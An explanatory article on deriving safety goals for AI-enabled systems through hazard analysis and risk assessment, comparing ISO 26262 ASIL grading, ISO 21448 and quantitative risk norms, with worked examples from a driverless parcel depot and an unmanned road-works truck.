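# How safety goals for AI systems are derived from hazard analysis and risk assessment

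## What a safety goal is and how it follows from a hazard

A safety goal is a top-level safety requirement on a whole system. It states what the system must never do, or limits how often the system may do it, so that the risk from a known hazard stays acceptable. For example, a syringe pump feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate. A wrong rate could injure the patient, so one safety goal might be that the pump never delivers the drug faster than prescribed. This goal covers the pump as a whole, and engineers later work out what its valves, sensors and software must each do to meet it.

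Engineers derive safety goals from hazard analysis, which looks for ways a system could lead to harm, and risk assessment, which judges how likely and severe that harm would be. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces the discipline to around 1950 and the dangers of space flight and some military technology. The early methods dealt with things that break, and methods for software followed in the 1980s. Engineers are now trying to extend both to AI components, whose behaviour comes from a trained model.

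The term "safety goal" has its most settled meaning in the car industry. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines it as a "top-level safety requirement as a result of the hazard analysis and risk assessment", according to the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어*. Several hazards can share one goal, and a single hazard can require more than one.

Nuclear regulators use the term "safety goal" more broadly. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Hierarchical Structure of Safety Goals for Nuclear Installations* (2019) arranges goals on four levels, and only the lower levels resemble a carmaker's safety goal. The top level is a goal for society, to protect people and the environment from radiation. The second contains goals for adequate protection, for instance that nuclear power should carry a low risk compared with other ways of generating electricity.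 The third covers general provisions such as independent layers of protection, and the fourth sets technical limits, such as a maximum temperature for the metal cladding around the fuel.

### Hazard, risk and the meaning of "safe"

Most industries take their basic safety vocabulary from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. For example, a vehicle moving towards a person it has not detected is a hazard.

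How bad that is depends on where it happens. The person may be standing in a lane where vehicles move slowly, or stepping out from between parked vans where traffic is fast. Car engineers call the combination of a hazard and an operational situation a hazardous event (Ansys, *ISO 26262 Definitions*), and they assess each combination separately. ISO/IEC use the term more broadly, for any event that can cause harm.

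Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, whether the hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. ISO/IEC name these factors but give no formula for combining them, and the methods for deriving safety goals combine them in quite different ways.

An acceptance criterion is the rule or number used to decide whether a risk is low enough. It can be a frequency or a comparison. For example, UN News (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026 that require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

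Whatever the criterion, some risk, called residual risk, remains after engineers have taken their measures. ISO/IEC accordingly define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protection from all hazards. What counts as tolerable depends on society's current values, technical feasibility and cost, so it can change as technology improves. Hazard analysis alone can't determine what is tolerable, so every safety goal rests partly on a judgement about how much harm people should accept, even where it is written as a purely technical limit.

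### A driverless vehicle in a depot

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) describes a prototype that moves delivery vans around a parcel depot without drivers. A driver leaves a van in a drop-off zone, the van travels between stations for washing, calibration, charging and loading, and a driver collects it from a pick-up zone. Workers on foot and human-driven service vehicles use the same site.

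Most of the sensing and computing is done by equipment in the building. Cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, cover the whole depot floor and feed a central computer. The computer detects vehicles and pedestrians, predicts where they will go and, ten times a second, sends each van a path to follow. Each van also has its own radar and camera to detect nearby obstacles, and can brake by itself. Staff can stop a van from a dashboard, or press a physical button that halts every vehicle within 10 metres. Engineers would now normally use a trained model to detect pedestrians, and the safety of the whole system depends on that detection.

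The vans have two speed ranges. Below 10 mph (16 km/h), a van stops within 10 metres and an impact is relatively mild. Between 10 and 25 mph (16 to 40 km/h), it needs more than 10 metres to stop, and a collision at the top of the range could kill. The depot can run as a controlled zone, where the operator restricts people's access to the areas where vans drive, or as an uncontrolled zone, where pedestrians may walk anywhere.

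A van's on-board sensors reach 10 metres, so above 10 mph it can't stop in time for a stationary person it first detects at that distance. It depends on the building's sensors to have detected the person earlier. If the radio link to the building fails or lags by more than 3 seconds, the van must stop. Pandey and colleagues justify the 3 seconds by stating that a van covers 10 metres in that time at 15 mph. But at 15 mph a van moves at 6.7 metres per second and covers about 20 metres, twice its sensing range. It would have to stay below about 7.5 mph to cover less than 10 metres. They also give 15 mph as the depot's speed limit, although the faster mode runs to 25 mph, at which a van would cover more than 33 metres before the rule took effect. The van's own emergency braking still works during those seconds, but the van follows an old plan for much further than its designers supposed. An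 error like this in the description of a system carries over into every safety goal that engineers derive from that description.

### The chain from system to operation

The methods for deriving safety goals differ in their middle steps, but they share one chain of work:

1. Engineers define the system and its use. They describe its users, its surroundings and its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which it is to operate. For the depot these include the perimeter, the speed range and the rules on where people may walk. The description also takes in misuse that anyone could predict, such as a worker who takes a short cut through a controlled zone.
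2. They look for hazards, including those that arise during maintenance and repair.
3. They assess the risk of each one against an acceptance criterion.
4. They state safety goals for the whole system.
5. They derive safety requirements, which are more detailed and apply to particular parts, such as the brakes or the software that detects people.
6. They gather evidence that the parts, and the system as a whole, meet those requirements.
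7. The operator keeps the system within its limits and reports what goes wrong, and the engineers revise the analysis.

ISO/IEC set an order of preference for reducing a risk that is too high: design changes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. In the depot, building the vans so that they cannot exceed 10 mph would be a design change, a fence would be a guard, and a warning sign would be information. The order is set this way because guards fail or people get round them, and people ignore signs.

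In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) insist on keeping system requirements, hazard analysis and safety requirements separate. System requirements describe what the system must do. For example, an aircraft's autopilot must hold altitude within some range. In hazard analysis, engineers examine those requirements and the system's environment to find what could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command. Safety requirements, which for Bloomfield and Rushby include what carmakers call safety goals, constrain the system so that this does not happen, or happens acceptably rarely. The worst aircraft failures must be so rare that engineers do not expect one in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of a type.

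The separation matters because a system can meet all its requirements and still be dangerous if those requirements don't address its hazards. It also lets engineers check that the safety requirements cover every hazard. After this check, they often have to return to hazard analysis because a safety measure can introduce a new hazard. For example, a fire-suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay addresses the hazard of fire, but its own failure is a new hazard.

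According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to build what the safety requirements specified. Investigators have instead found the faults in the requirements themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, whose flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The safety analysis had not accounted for that sensor failing. If the same pattern holds for systems with AI components, better testing of the model will not make up for a badly chosen safety goal.

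### Three techniques for finding hazards and their causes

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts take each intended function and use a list of guidewords to ask what would happen if it deviated. The list in the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) includes "none", "too much", "too little", "too late", "opposite" and "other than". For the depot, Pandey and colleagues used four: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. Applying "more than intended" to the throttle gives unintended acceleration, and applying "intermittent" to the radio link gives a van that receives its path too late.

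In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace each failure to its effect on the system. For the syringe pump, they might start with a valve that sticks and ask whether the patient could then receive the wrong dose.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. Engineers put the hazard, here the wrong dosage rate, at the top and work down through its possible causes to basic faults. They join branches with "or" where any one cause is enough and with "and" where all must occur together. If two causes A and B are independent, the probability that both occur is P(A) × P(B), so a backup can make a rare failure much rarer. This formula doesn't hold when the causes have something in common, such as the same low sun shining into two cameras that back each other up. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, defines dependent failures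 as those whose probability of occurring together does not equal the product of their individual probabilities.

### The safety case

The evidence from this work goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers often begin it early and revise it throughout the system's life. In many industries, regulators rely on it when deciding whether to approve the system.

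The safety case is central to the new UN rules for driverless vehicles. Under the draft, manufacturers use it to show that they have defined safety objectives, found and reduced hazards, and tested the system enough for its intended scope, according to *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Manufacturers must also monitor vehicles in service, report safety-relevant occurrences and use them to refine the list of hazards. A parallel draft, UN Regulation No. 185, covers the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. The Secretary-General received it on 28 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless countries block it within six months of being notified (United Nations, 2026).

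### What a trained model changes

Conventional engineers write down what a component should do and then build it to match. With a trained model, part of the specification comes from the training data. A developer can require that a detector find every person on foot, but what it recognises as a person depends on its training examples. If the depot's examples all show people standing upright, the detector may miss a worker crouching to pick up a parcel, even though nobody decided to exclude crouching workers. The Institution of Engineering and Technology gives the example of a model trained on people of one ethnicity that may fail to identify others. Such gaps are hard to find by inspection. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers normally show that a component meets its specification by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

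A model can also be wrong when nothing has broken. In ISO's vocabulary, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, while an error is a gap between a computed value and the true one. A fault can cause an error, but so can unforeseen operating conditions. When the depot's detector misses the crouching worker, every camera, cable and processor may be working properly. Engineers call such a limit of performance or specification a functional insufficiency. ISO 26262 excludes this hazard because it covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. Carmakers have since written a companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality, which covers whether a system is safe when it works as designed. McDermid and colleagues observe that, in earlier practice, engineers had mostly assumed such a system was safe.

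Performance can also change after approval, even if nobody modifies the software, because conditions in service can drift away from those in the training data. Engineers call this distribution shift. Winter clothing, new uniforms or a different floor surface could each lower a detector's success rate. A model that keeps learning in service can also change by itself. The Institution of Engineering and Technology therefore recommends repeating the risk assessment during operation and, in many cases, adding a monitor, a simpler component with fixed rules that blocks any model output outside safe limits.

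Deriving safety goals for general-purpose models, such as large language models, is difficult from the first step, hazard analysis, because developers do not know where customers will use the models. In an example from McDermid and colleagues, a humanoid robot needs strict limits on force in a care home, where it touches frail people, but in a factory the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. Aviation avoids this problem by assessing software only in a known setting. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

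### Four ways to derive a goal

Carmakers grade each hazardous event and give the resulting safety goal an integrity level, which specifies how rigorously the system must meet the goal. Other engineers start with the total amount of harm that society will accept and divide it among the hazards and parts of a system. Analysts who use systems-theoretic methods treat accidents as failures of control and derive constraints that human or machine controllers must maintain. Developers of general-purpose models set capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they must apply stated safeguards or stop.

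The disagreements between these methods concern three questions. Can a team list all the hazards of an AI system, and would another team rate them the same way? Can a safety goal be turned into requirements on a component that learned its behaviour from data? And how should the goal limit the system once it is in service and conditions change?

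## Grading each hazardous event

Car engineers grade each hazardous event and reserve the most rigorous development for the worst. A failed rear light gets a lower grade than steering that turns by itself at speed, because other drivers can usually still see the car, but nobody can do much about the steering.

The procedure in ISO 26262 gives each safety goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The level determines which of the standard's requirements apply. Because the scale is shared, a carmaker can order a part to ASIL B and the supplier knows what work that involves. The current edition dates from 2018, and ISO had a working draft of its successor in March 2026.

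### From malfunction to grade

Engineers first list what the system does and how each function could malfunction. They then rate every resulting hazardous event on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list these classes:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
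|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | – | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Some teams add a class E0 for situations so unlikely that they need no grade.

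Exposure means how often the vehicle is in the situation, such as driving near pedestrians. None of the three scales includes the probability of the malfunction itself. Engineers assume that the malfunction has happened and ask what would follow, and the resulting grade determines how hard they must work to make the malfunction rare.

A fixed table converts the three classes into a grade. The grade "QM" (quality management) means that the company's ordinary quality processes are enough.

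| Severity and controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, C1 | QM | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, C2 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S1, C3 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2, C1 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S2, C2 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2, C3 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3, C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S3, C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3, C3 | A | B | C | D |

The table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Unwanted steering on a busy motorway scores S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10, so it is rated ASIL D. Because the classes are added, one step on any scale counts as much as one step on any other. A team can therefore offset the severity of a possible death by making the situation rarer, which matters a great deal in the depot.

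Several hazardous events often lead to the same safety goal. The goal then takes the highest of their grades, so that milder events do not lower the grade set by a more severe one.

Engineers also specify a safe state for the goal, which Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes as the state a device enters after detecting a failure, to minimise harm. A depot van's safe state is standing still with the brakes on, but the safe state for a car in the fast lane of a motorway is much less obvious, because stopping there creates a new hazard.

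The fault-tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the earliest moment at which a hazardous event could follow if nothing intervened. The system must detect the fault and reach the safe state within this interval. The depot's rule for a lost radio link, which allows a 3-second wait, can break this condition. Suppose the link fails while a van is travelling at 15 mph, with a worker standing 20 metres ahead on its planned path. The van would reach the worker in about 3 seconds, so the wait would leave no time for braking.

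The requirements for each grade depend on the technology. For hardware, engineers calculate how often random failures would violate the goal and compare the result with a limit for that ASIL. For software, there is no generally accepted way to measure such a rate, according to *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025). Higher grades instead require stricter methods of design, review and testing, which earlier projects have found to work. This leaves a gap for AI components, because ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's guidance on them, does not yet vary its development methods by grade.

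### The depot's six goals

Pandey and colleagues found eight malfunctions in their depot system. On the van, obstacle detection or braking can fail, or unintended acceleration can occur. The radio link can fail completely or intermittently. The building's sensors can stop detecting anything, its software can predict movements wrongly, and the emergency stop can be unavailable. In their analysis, all eight lead to a collision with a pedestrian. They list no collision with a human-driven service vehicle, although such vehicles share the site.

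Each of the six safety goals was graded for three combinations of speed and access. "Slow" means below 10 mph, and "fast" means 10 to 25 mph.

| Safety goal | Slow, controlled zone | Fast, controlled zone | Fast, uncontrolled zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van detects obstacles within its stopping distance and avoids them | QM | QM | B |
| The brakes stop the van fully and survive any single failure | QM | QM | B |
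| Acceleration and speed stay within set limits | A | A | C |
| The radio link is robust and monitored for disconnection | QM | QM | A |
| The building's sensors detect obstacles in a van's path | QM | A | C |
| An emergency stop is available at all times | QM | A | C |

Speed raises the severity, and letting people walk anywhere raises the exposure. Pandey and colleagues do not publish the individual classes, but the rating table narrows them down. An event with severity S3 and grade C must have either exposure E4 and controllability C2, or exposure E3 and controllability C3.

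The easiest way to lower the grades is to keep people out. With the vans at high speed, restricting access lowers the grade for the building's sensing from ASIL C to ASIL A. Slowing the vans as well lowers it to QM. Pandey and colleagues therefore recommend starting with slow vans in controlled zones, then allowing faster vans in the same zones, and moving to uncontrolled zones last.

That plan depends on the access restrictions holding, and none of the six goals covers them. If someone leaves a gate open, fast vans will be running in an uncontrolled zone with sensing that engineers developed to ASIL A, although the analysis requires ASIL C there. A seventh goal could cover this case, for instance that no van exceeds 10 mph while an unauthorised person is in the zone. It should carry ASIL C because it would prevent the ASIL C events. The speed limit already has a goal, the only one whose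 grade stays above QM in the slow, controlled setting.

The published grades also leave out slow vans among pedestrians in an uncontrolled zone. Many depots would presumably want this arrangement because it needs no fences. Pandey and colleagues conclude that high-speed or uncontrolled operation requires ASIL B to C, but their grades support this only for operation that is both high-speed and uncontrolled. Their grades for fast vans in a controlled zone go no higher than ASIL A.

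### How a steering limit relieved perception

Companies rarely publish their hazard analyses, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) contains a complete one, with reasons for every rating, for a German truck that shields road workers from traffic. The unmanned truck follows a working vehicle along the hard shoulder of a motorway at no more than 12 km/h. Normally it stays about 90 metres behind and uses its sensors to find the lane markings and the vehicle ahead. Where slip roads join or leave, it closes up to about 10 metres and relies mainly on motion data sent by radio.

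The obvious danger is that the truck drifts into the right-hand lane, where traffic is much faster. The team's early goal was that the truck must not cross the hard-shoulder marking. This goal was rated ASIL D, so the perception, control logic, steering and brakes that keep the truck in place were given the same rating. Perception would have been the hard part, since it had to recognise lane markings in an open environment with endless variations.

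The team then split the event in two. In the severe version, the steering turns as far as it physically can, and the truck swings across the motorway faster than other drivers can react. This is rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. In the milder version, the steering stays within a set limit and the truck drifts sideways at around 0.4 metres per second. At that rate, the truck takes 2.5 seconds to move one metre into the lane, and drivers behind can usually brake or steer round it.

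The team rated the slow drift for two kinds of traffic. In a convoy of lorries, the first lorry hides the truck from the one behind, so control is harder (C2), but the vehicles would only touch lightly (S2). A car driver can see the truck easily (C1) but could die in the collision (S3). Exposure is E4 in both cases, so the ratings in each add up to 8, which gives ASIL B.

Stolte and colleagues added a goal that the steering must never exceed its specified range, and gave it ASIL D. The goal of staying behind the lane marking dropped to ASIL B, as did perception and the control logic. The steering limit is far easier to build to ASIL D because it only compares the steering angle and its rate of change with fixed numbers, which requires no camera or trained model.

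The engineers also restricted the truck to the hard shoulder and slip lanes. They had originally meant it to drive round obstacles by using the motorway lane, but this proved too difficult for the project's resources. Dropping that function removed its hazards, which grading could not have done.

Other ratings in the analysis are less robust. The team rated detecting and stopping for people on the hard shoulder as QM, reasoning that the truck is slow (S2), obstacles appear only about once a week (E2), and a person can easily step aside (C1). But an injured driver lying beside a crashed car cannot step aside, and changing only controllability to C3 would raise the grade to A.

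Similarly, the goal of detecting that the leading vehicle is missing was rated QM because the team set exposure at E0, given that the operating instructions forbid starting without one. With the E4 that the team used for everyday operation, the same events would have reached ASIL B. The two-grade difference in rigour therefore depends on staff following an instruction, which is the kind of measure that ISO/IEC rank last.

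Stolte and colleagues had a lot of freedom in grading these examples. They based severity and controllability entirely on expert judgement, and needed several rounds before everyone accepted the result. A later section examines whether a different team would agree with them.

### Grades in other industries

ISO 26262 is adapted from IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems in industry. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each further level is ten times stricter. SIL 4 allows at most 10⁻⁸, which is one failure in about 11,000 years of operation. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard instead gives a probability of failure each time it is needed, from at most 10⁻¹ for SIL 1 to at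 most 10⁻⁴ for SIL 4. An engineer who has calculated a tolerable failure rate can therefore look up the level directly. Under ISO 26262, as Werling and colleagues point out, a team has to go through the severity, exposure and controllability classes even if it has already calculated the rate.

Aviation grades mainly by severity. Engineers consider what would happen if each aircraft function were lost or went wrong, and classify the resulting failure condition from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), this class then sets a development assurance level from E to A, with some allowance for the system's architecture. Aviation has no separate exposure scale to lower the level, whereas in cars an uncontrollable event that could kill gets only ASIL A if the situation is very rare. Aviation's letters also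 run in the opposite order to ASILs, with A as the strictest level.

Railways also use SILs. Delseny and colleagues report that the European standard for railway signalling software accepts AI for tasks such as predicting faults, but only at SIL 0, which is below the lowest safety grade. Under that standard, a high grade on a safety goal is therefore a reason not to use a trained model to meet it.

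Under ISO 14971, each medical device manufacturer defines its own scales of severity and probability instead of using a universal table, and decides in advance which combinations it will accept. The syringe pump's manufacturer would estimate how likely the pump is to deliver a wrong dose, multiply this by the chance that such a dose injures the patient, and compare the result with its criteria. In 2023, the American and British standards bodies AAMI and BSI published guidance on machine learning that keeps this process and adds hazards for manufacturers to consider, including biased training data and clinicians who trust a model's output too readily. ISO 14971's approach suits devices as different as a thermometer and a surgical robot, but two manufacturers can accept different risks for similar products.

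### Hazards without a malfunction

Critics of ISO 26262 object that it covers only malfunctions. It excludes what ISO calls nominal performance, so engineers take the vehicle's specified behaviour as given and analyse only departures from it.

Werling and colleagues, who describe the safety work on a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams, use potholes as an example. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down on a damaged road, a car that hits a pothole at full speed is still meeting its specification. Since there is no malfunction, there is no hazardous event to rate and no safety goal.

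Adding the missing requirement helps with potholes, but much less with perception. In another of their examples, a car must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. No current perception system can do this every time, and intensive testing will always turn up violations. The depot has the same difficulty, since its designers require the building's sensors to detect all vehicles and pedestrians "all the time". Engineers can never finish if they treat every miss as a fault to eliminate, but if they leave misses out of the analysis, no safety goal will cover the most likely way for the system to hurt someone.

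Carmakers deal with such misses under the companion standard, ISO 21448. Engineers look for functional insufficiencies and for the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun shining into a camera. If the resulting event could injure someone and people could not reliably control it, the team needs an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. The criterion might require that the system be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, or that its benefits outweigh any new risks. The team then breaks this criterion down into validation targets, which are measurable results to reach in simulation, on a test track or on the road.

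Delseny and colleagues describe one such target for automatic emergency braking. Engineers use accident data to estimate how often rear-end collisions happen without the system. The system must not cause hazardous events more often than that, so the engineers can calculate how many kilometres of driving data they need at each speed limit. Werling and colleagues suggest one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours as a possible target for a car with an attentive driver. By standard statistics, about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure would support that rate with 95% confidence, if the test driving is representative.

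Applying the two standards to the same function can give different results. Abbaspour and colleagues consider a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads while they keep watching the traffic. A trained perception component checks whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver lets go of the wheel where manual steering is still necessary.

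Abbaspour and colleagues rated this event S2 and C2, but rated the goal QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. The rating table allows this only if exposure is E1 or E2. Even when exposure is low, ISO 21448 requires the team to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the sake of the example, Abbaspour and colleagues assume that it is not, and add a requirement for different kinds of sensor to confirm that the car is on a suitable road. They argue that many companies read QM as "not safety-relevant", which can be wrong for a trained component.

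Engineers can also add to the system's list of functions. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, applied the ISO 26262 procedure to SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator and follows instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. If the car is designed to follow instructions, obeying is not a malfunction. Yu and colleagues therefore listed "reject dangerous instructions" as one of the system's functions, alongside reaching the destination and interpreting the camera image. Obeying the passenger then counts as a failure of that function, which the team can rate in each of nine situations, such as overtaking or crossing an intersection. This works well, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of, a limit that also applies to ordinary road hazards such as potholes.

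ISO 21448 answers the objection well in principle but less well in practice. Werling and colleagues complain that it is vague about how to turn a risk limit for the whole vehicle into a performance figure for each component, which a team developing a detector needs. Teams that use two standards together also have to do extra work to keep them consistent.

BMW's team merged the two analyses at the top level. For each scenario, the team asks what the car might do wrong, without yet considering whether the cause would be a software bug, a broken part or a weak detector. In one scenario, the car ahead steers round a vehicle that is partly blocking the lane. This happens about once in 50 hours of driving, and the team rated it S3, E2 and C3. The result is an ASIL B safety goal to avoid the collision, whatever its cause.

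### Controllability without a driver

The controllability scale was made for cars with drivers. It rates whether a person who is already holding the wheel and watching the road can prevent harm, which is why many driver-assistance functions get low grades. When nobody is driving, the grade can't count on that person's help.

Researchers working for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, identified five hazards in a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane and graded each one at different levels of automation. With an attentive driver, the grades ranged from ASIL B to ASIL D. Every hazard was graded ASIL D at Level 3, where the driver may look away but must take over on request, and at Levels 4 and 5, which need no driver for some or all journeys. Every hazard was also graded ASIL D at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to keep watching, if the design made it easy to stop paying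 attention. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, likewise concluded that a hazard's grade can change with the level of automation.

When everything is rated ASIL D, a team can't use the grade to decide where to concentrate. Defenders of the method can argue that the rating is correct, because steering a car full of people who are not watching is that critical. Manufacturers also have established ways to reach ASIL D, such as redundant parts and plausibility checks on signals. These methods work for steering motors and brakes but don't help much with a trained detector, because they assume that engineers can find and remove faults.

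A steering limit worked well for the road-works truck but solves less of the problem here. In a car with an attentive driver, the limit prevents violent swerves, and the driver corrects any remaining gentle drift. Werling and colleagues argue that this arrangement no longer works from Level 3 upwards. With no driver ready to correct the drift, the perception and control software must meet the demanding requirements. The truck avoided this problem because it is slow, keeps to the hard shoulder and has no passengers.

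Because nobody was on board, Stolte and colleagues based the controllability rating on whether other road users could avoid the truck, instead of on a driver's reactions. ISO 26262 permits this, since it counts the reactions of other people in traffic as well as the driver's. This approach shifts part of the responsibility for safety to people who never agreed to take it on, and the grade depends on how alert and quick they are.

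The depot analysis counts more towards controllability than the standard allows. Pandey and colleagues explain that obstacle detection and braking need only ASIL B because the van's automatic emergency braking provides "a degree of controllability". But emergency braking is part of the machine, and it is the function that these two goals protect. If the van's obstacle detection or brakes have failed, emergency braking cannot work either. If it were not counted, controllability would probably be one class worse, and both goals would rise to ASIL C, the same level as the building's sensing.

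Werling and colleagues instead include any factor that could prevent the collision, other than a human reaction, in the description of the scenario, where it may lower the exposure class. The grade then depends more on exposure, which is also harder to estimate without a driver because an automated vehicle chooses its own speed, distance and route, and these partly determine which situations it encounters.

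## Setting a budget of harm and dividing it

For a car with a driver, engineers can estimate exposure from statistics on how people drive, because the system has little influence on where the owner goes. In the depot, the central computer could keep vans away from the loading area during a change of shift, so they would meet far fewer people on foot. Exposure therefore depends partly on the design. If engineers treat exposure as fixed, they have to guess how the vehicle will drive before they have set the goals that shape its driving.

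*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) makes this a central criticism of grading and proposes starting from the harm instead. Someone first sets a limit on how often injuries of each severity may occur. Engineers then divide each limit among the kinds of incident that could cause those injuries, and each share becomes a safety goal.

Their example is a fault that leaves a car able to brake at no more than 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is a hazard with a human driver, who expects harder braking and may discover the fault too late. Analysts can estimate how often drivers need to brake harder than 4 m/s². But an automated vehicle that detects its weakened brakes can slow down and leave longer gaps. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, so a vehicle that loses half its braking force keeps the same braking distance if it slows from 25 mph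 to about 18 mph. If its designers also program it to treat braking above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it will rarely need to brake much harder than 4 m/s².

Exposure also varies with time and place. Snow is seasonal, and pedestrians run across some streets much more often than others. An exposure class chosen during design has to cover all these conditions, whereas a vehicle on the road can adapt using current information.

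Engineers who prefer grading can reply that they first estimate exposure, then design the vehicle and correct the estimate. Some of Warg's group tried such a method in 2016 and found it difficult to define hazards for driving decisions. They accept that repeated analysis may be feasible for a vehicle as simple as the German road-works truck, but doubt that it would work for more advanced ones.

### The quantitative risk norm

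A quantitative risk norm is a short list of consequence classes, each with a maximum frequency that is lower for worse consequences. Warg and colleagues illustrate it with three classes of injury (light, moderate and fatal) and three classes of less serious consequences, such as a frightened pedestrian or damaged bodywork. The same norm applies throughout the ODD, and a manufacturer can use it for many variants of a vehicle.

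Engineers then sort incidents into types according to what the vehicle hits and how fast. A type can also be a near miss, such as coming within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h. The types must not overlap, and together they must include every conceivable incident. Warg and colleagues argue from this that their set of goals is complete.

For a type to be useful, engineers must be able to estimate the injuries it causes. A boundary at 10 km/h therefore makes sense if severe injuries become much more likely above that speed, but separating collisions at 17 km/h from those at 19 km/h probably does not. The type must also correspond to something the vehicle can act on. A separate type for pedestrians with haemophilia would be pointless, because no perception system could recognise them.

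Suppose there are n incident types. Let fₖ be the permitted frequency of type k, pⱼₖ the fraction of those incidents that lead to consequence class j, and Fⱼ the maximum frequency for that class. The norm is met if, for every class j:

pⱼ₁f₁ + pⱼ₂f₂ + … + pⱼₙfₙ < Fⱼ

Each type gives one safety goal. The goal for slow collisions with people on foot or on bicycles is "Avoid collision Ego↔VRU, with 0 < Δv < 10 km/h, to below f". "Ego" is the automated vehicle, "VRU" is a vulnerable road user, Δv is the impact speed, and f is the permitted frequency, which replaces the ASIL.

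This goal applies whatever the cause. If a depot van hits a worker, the collision counts against the same limit whether the detector missed a crouching person, the brakes failed or the radio link dropped out. Engineers no longer need separate analyses for malfunctions and functional insufficiencies.

Frequencies can also be added together, unlike grades. Under ISO 26262, thousands of software elements can inherit an ASIL A rating from one safety goal, and the team can still claim ASIL A for the whole, even though any one of those elements could violate the goal. If a thousand independent causes each have a frequency of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the total is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the team can see that this is too high.

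But the arithmetic requires a figure for every cause, including software bugs, whose rate engineers can't reliably measure. Warg and colleagues allow teams to keep using the ASIL methods as evidence against such faults, so part of the budget would still rest on judgement. The goals also give designers less specific guidance. A brake engineer can design directly for a requirement that the brakes survive any single failure, but if the goal is a limit on collisions, the team still has to work out the braking performance and reaction times.

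### A budget for the depot

In an invented example for the depot, the operator accepts one moderate injury per million hours of van operation. Engineers propose allowing two collisions with pedestrians per million hours at impact speeds below 10 km/h, and expect 30% of them to cause a moderate injury. These collisions would produce 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 moderate injuries per million hours, which leaves 0.4 for faster collisions.

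If 40% of faster collisions cause a moderate injury, the remaining 0.4 would permit one such collision per million hours. But faster collisions can also kill. Suppose the operator accepts 0.02 deaths per million hours, and one faster collision in ten is fatal. That limits faster collisions to 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2 per million hours. This limit has to apply because it is five times stricter than the one based on moderate injuries.

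| Incident type | Permitted per million hours | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision below 10 km/h | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Collision at 10 km/h or more | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Total | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Budget | – | 1 | 0.02 |

The depot would have two safety goals for pedestrians, one for each row of collisions, in place of the six goals that Pandey and colleagues derived from malfunctions. About a third of the budget for moderate injuries is left over, so engineers could permit three slow collisions per million hours instead of two and still meet these limits.

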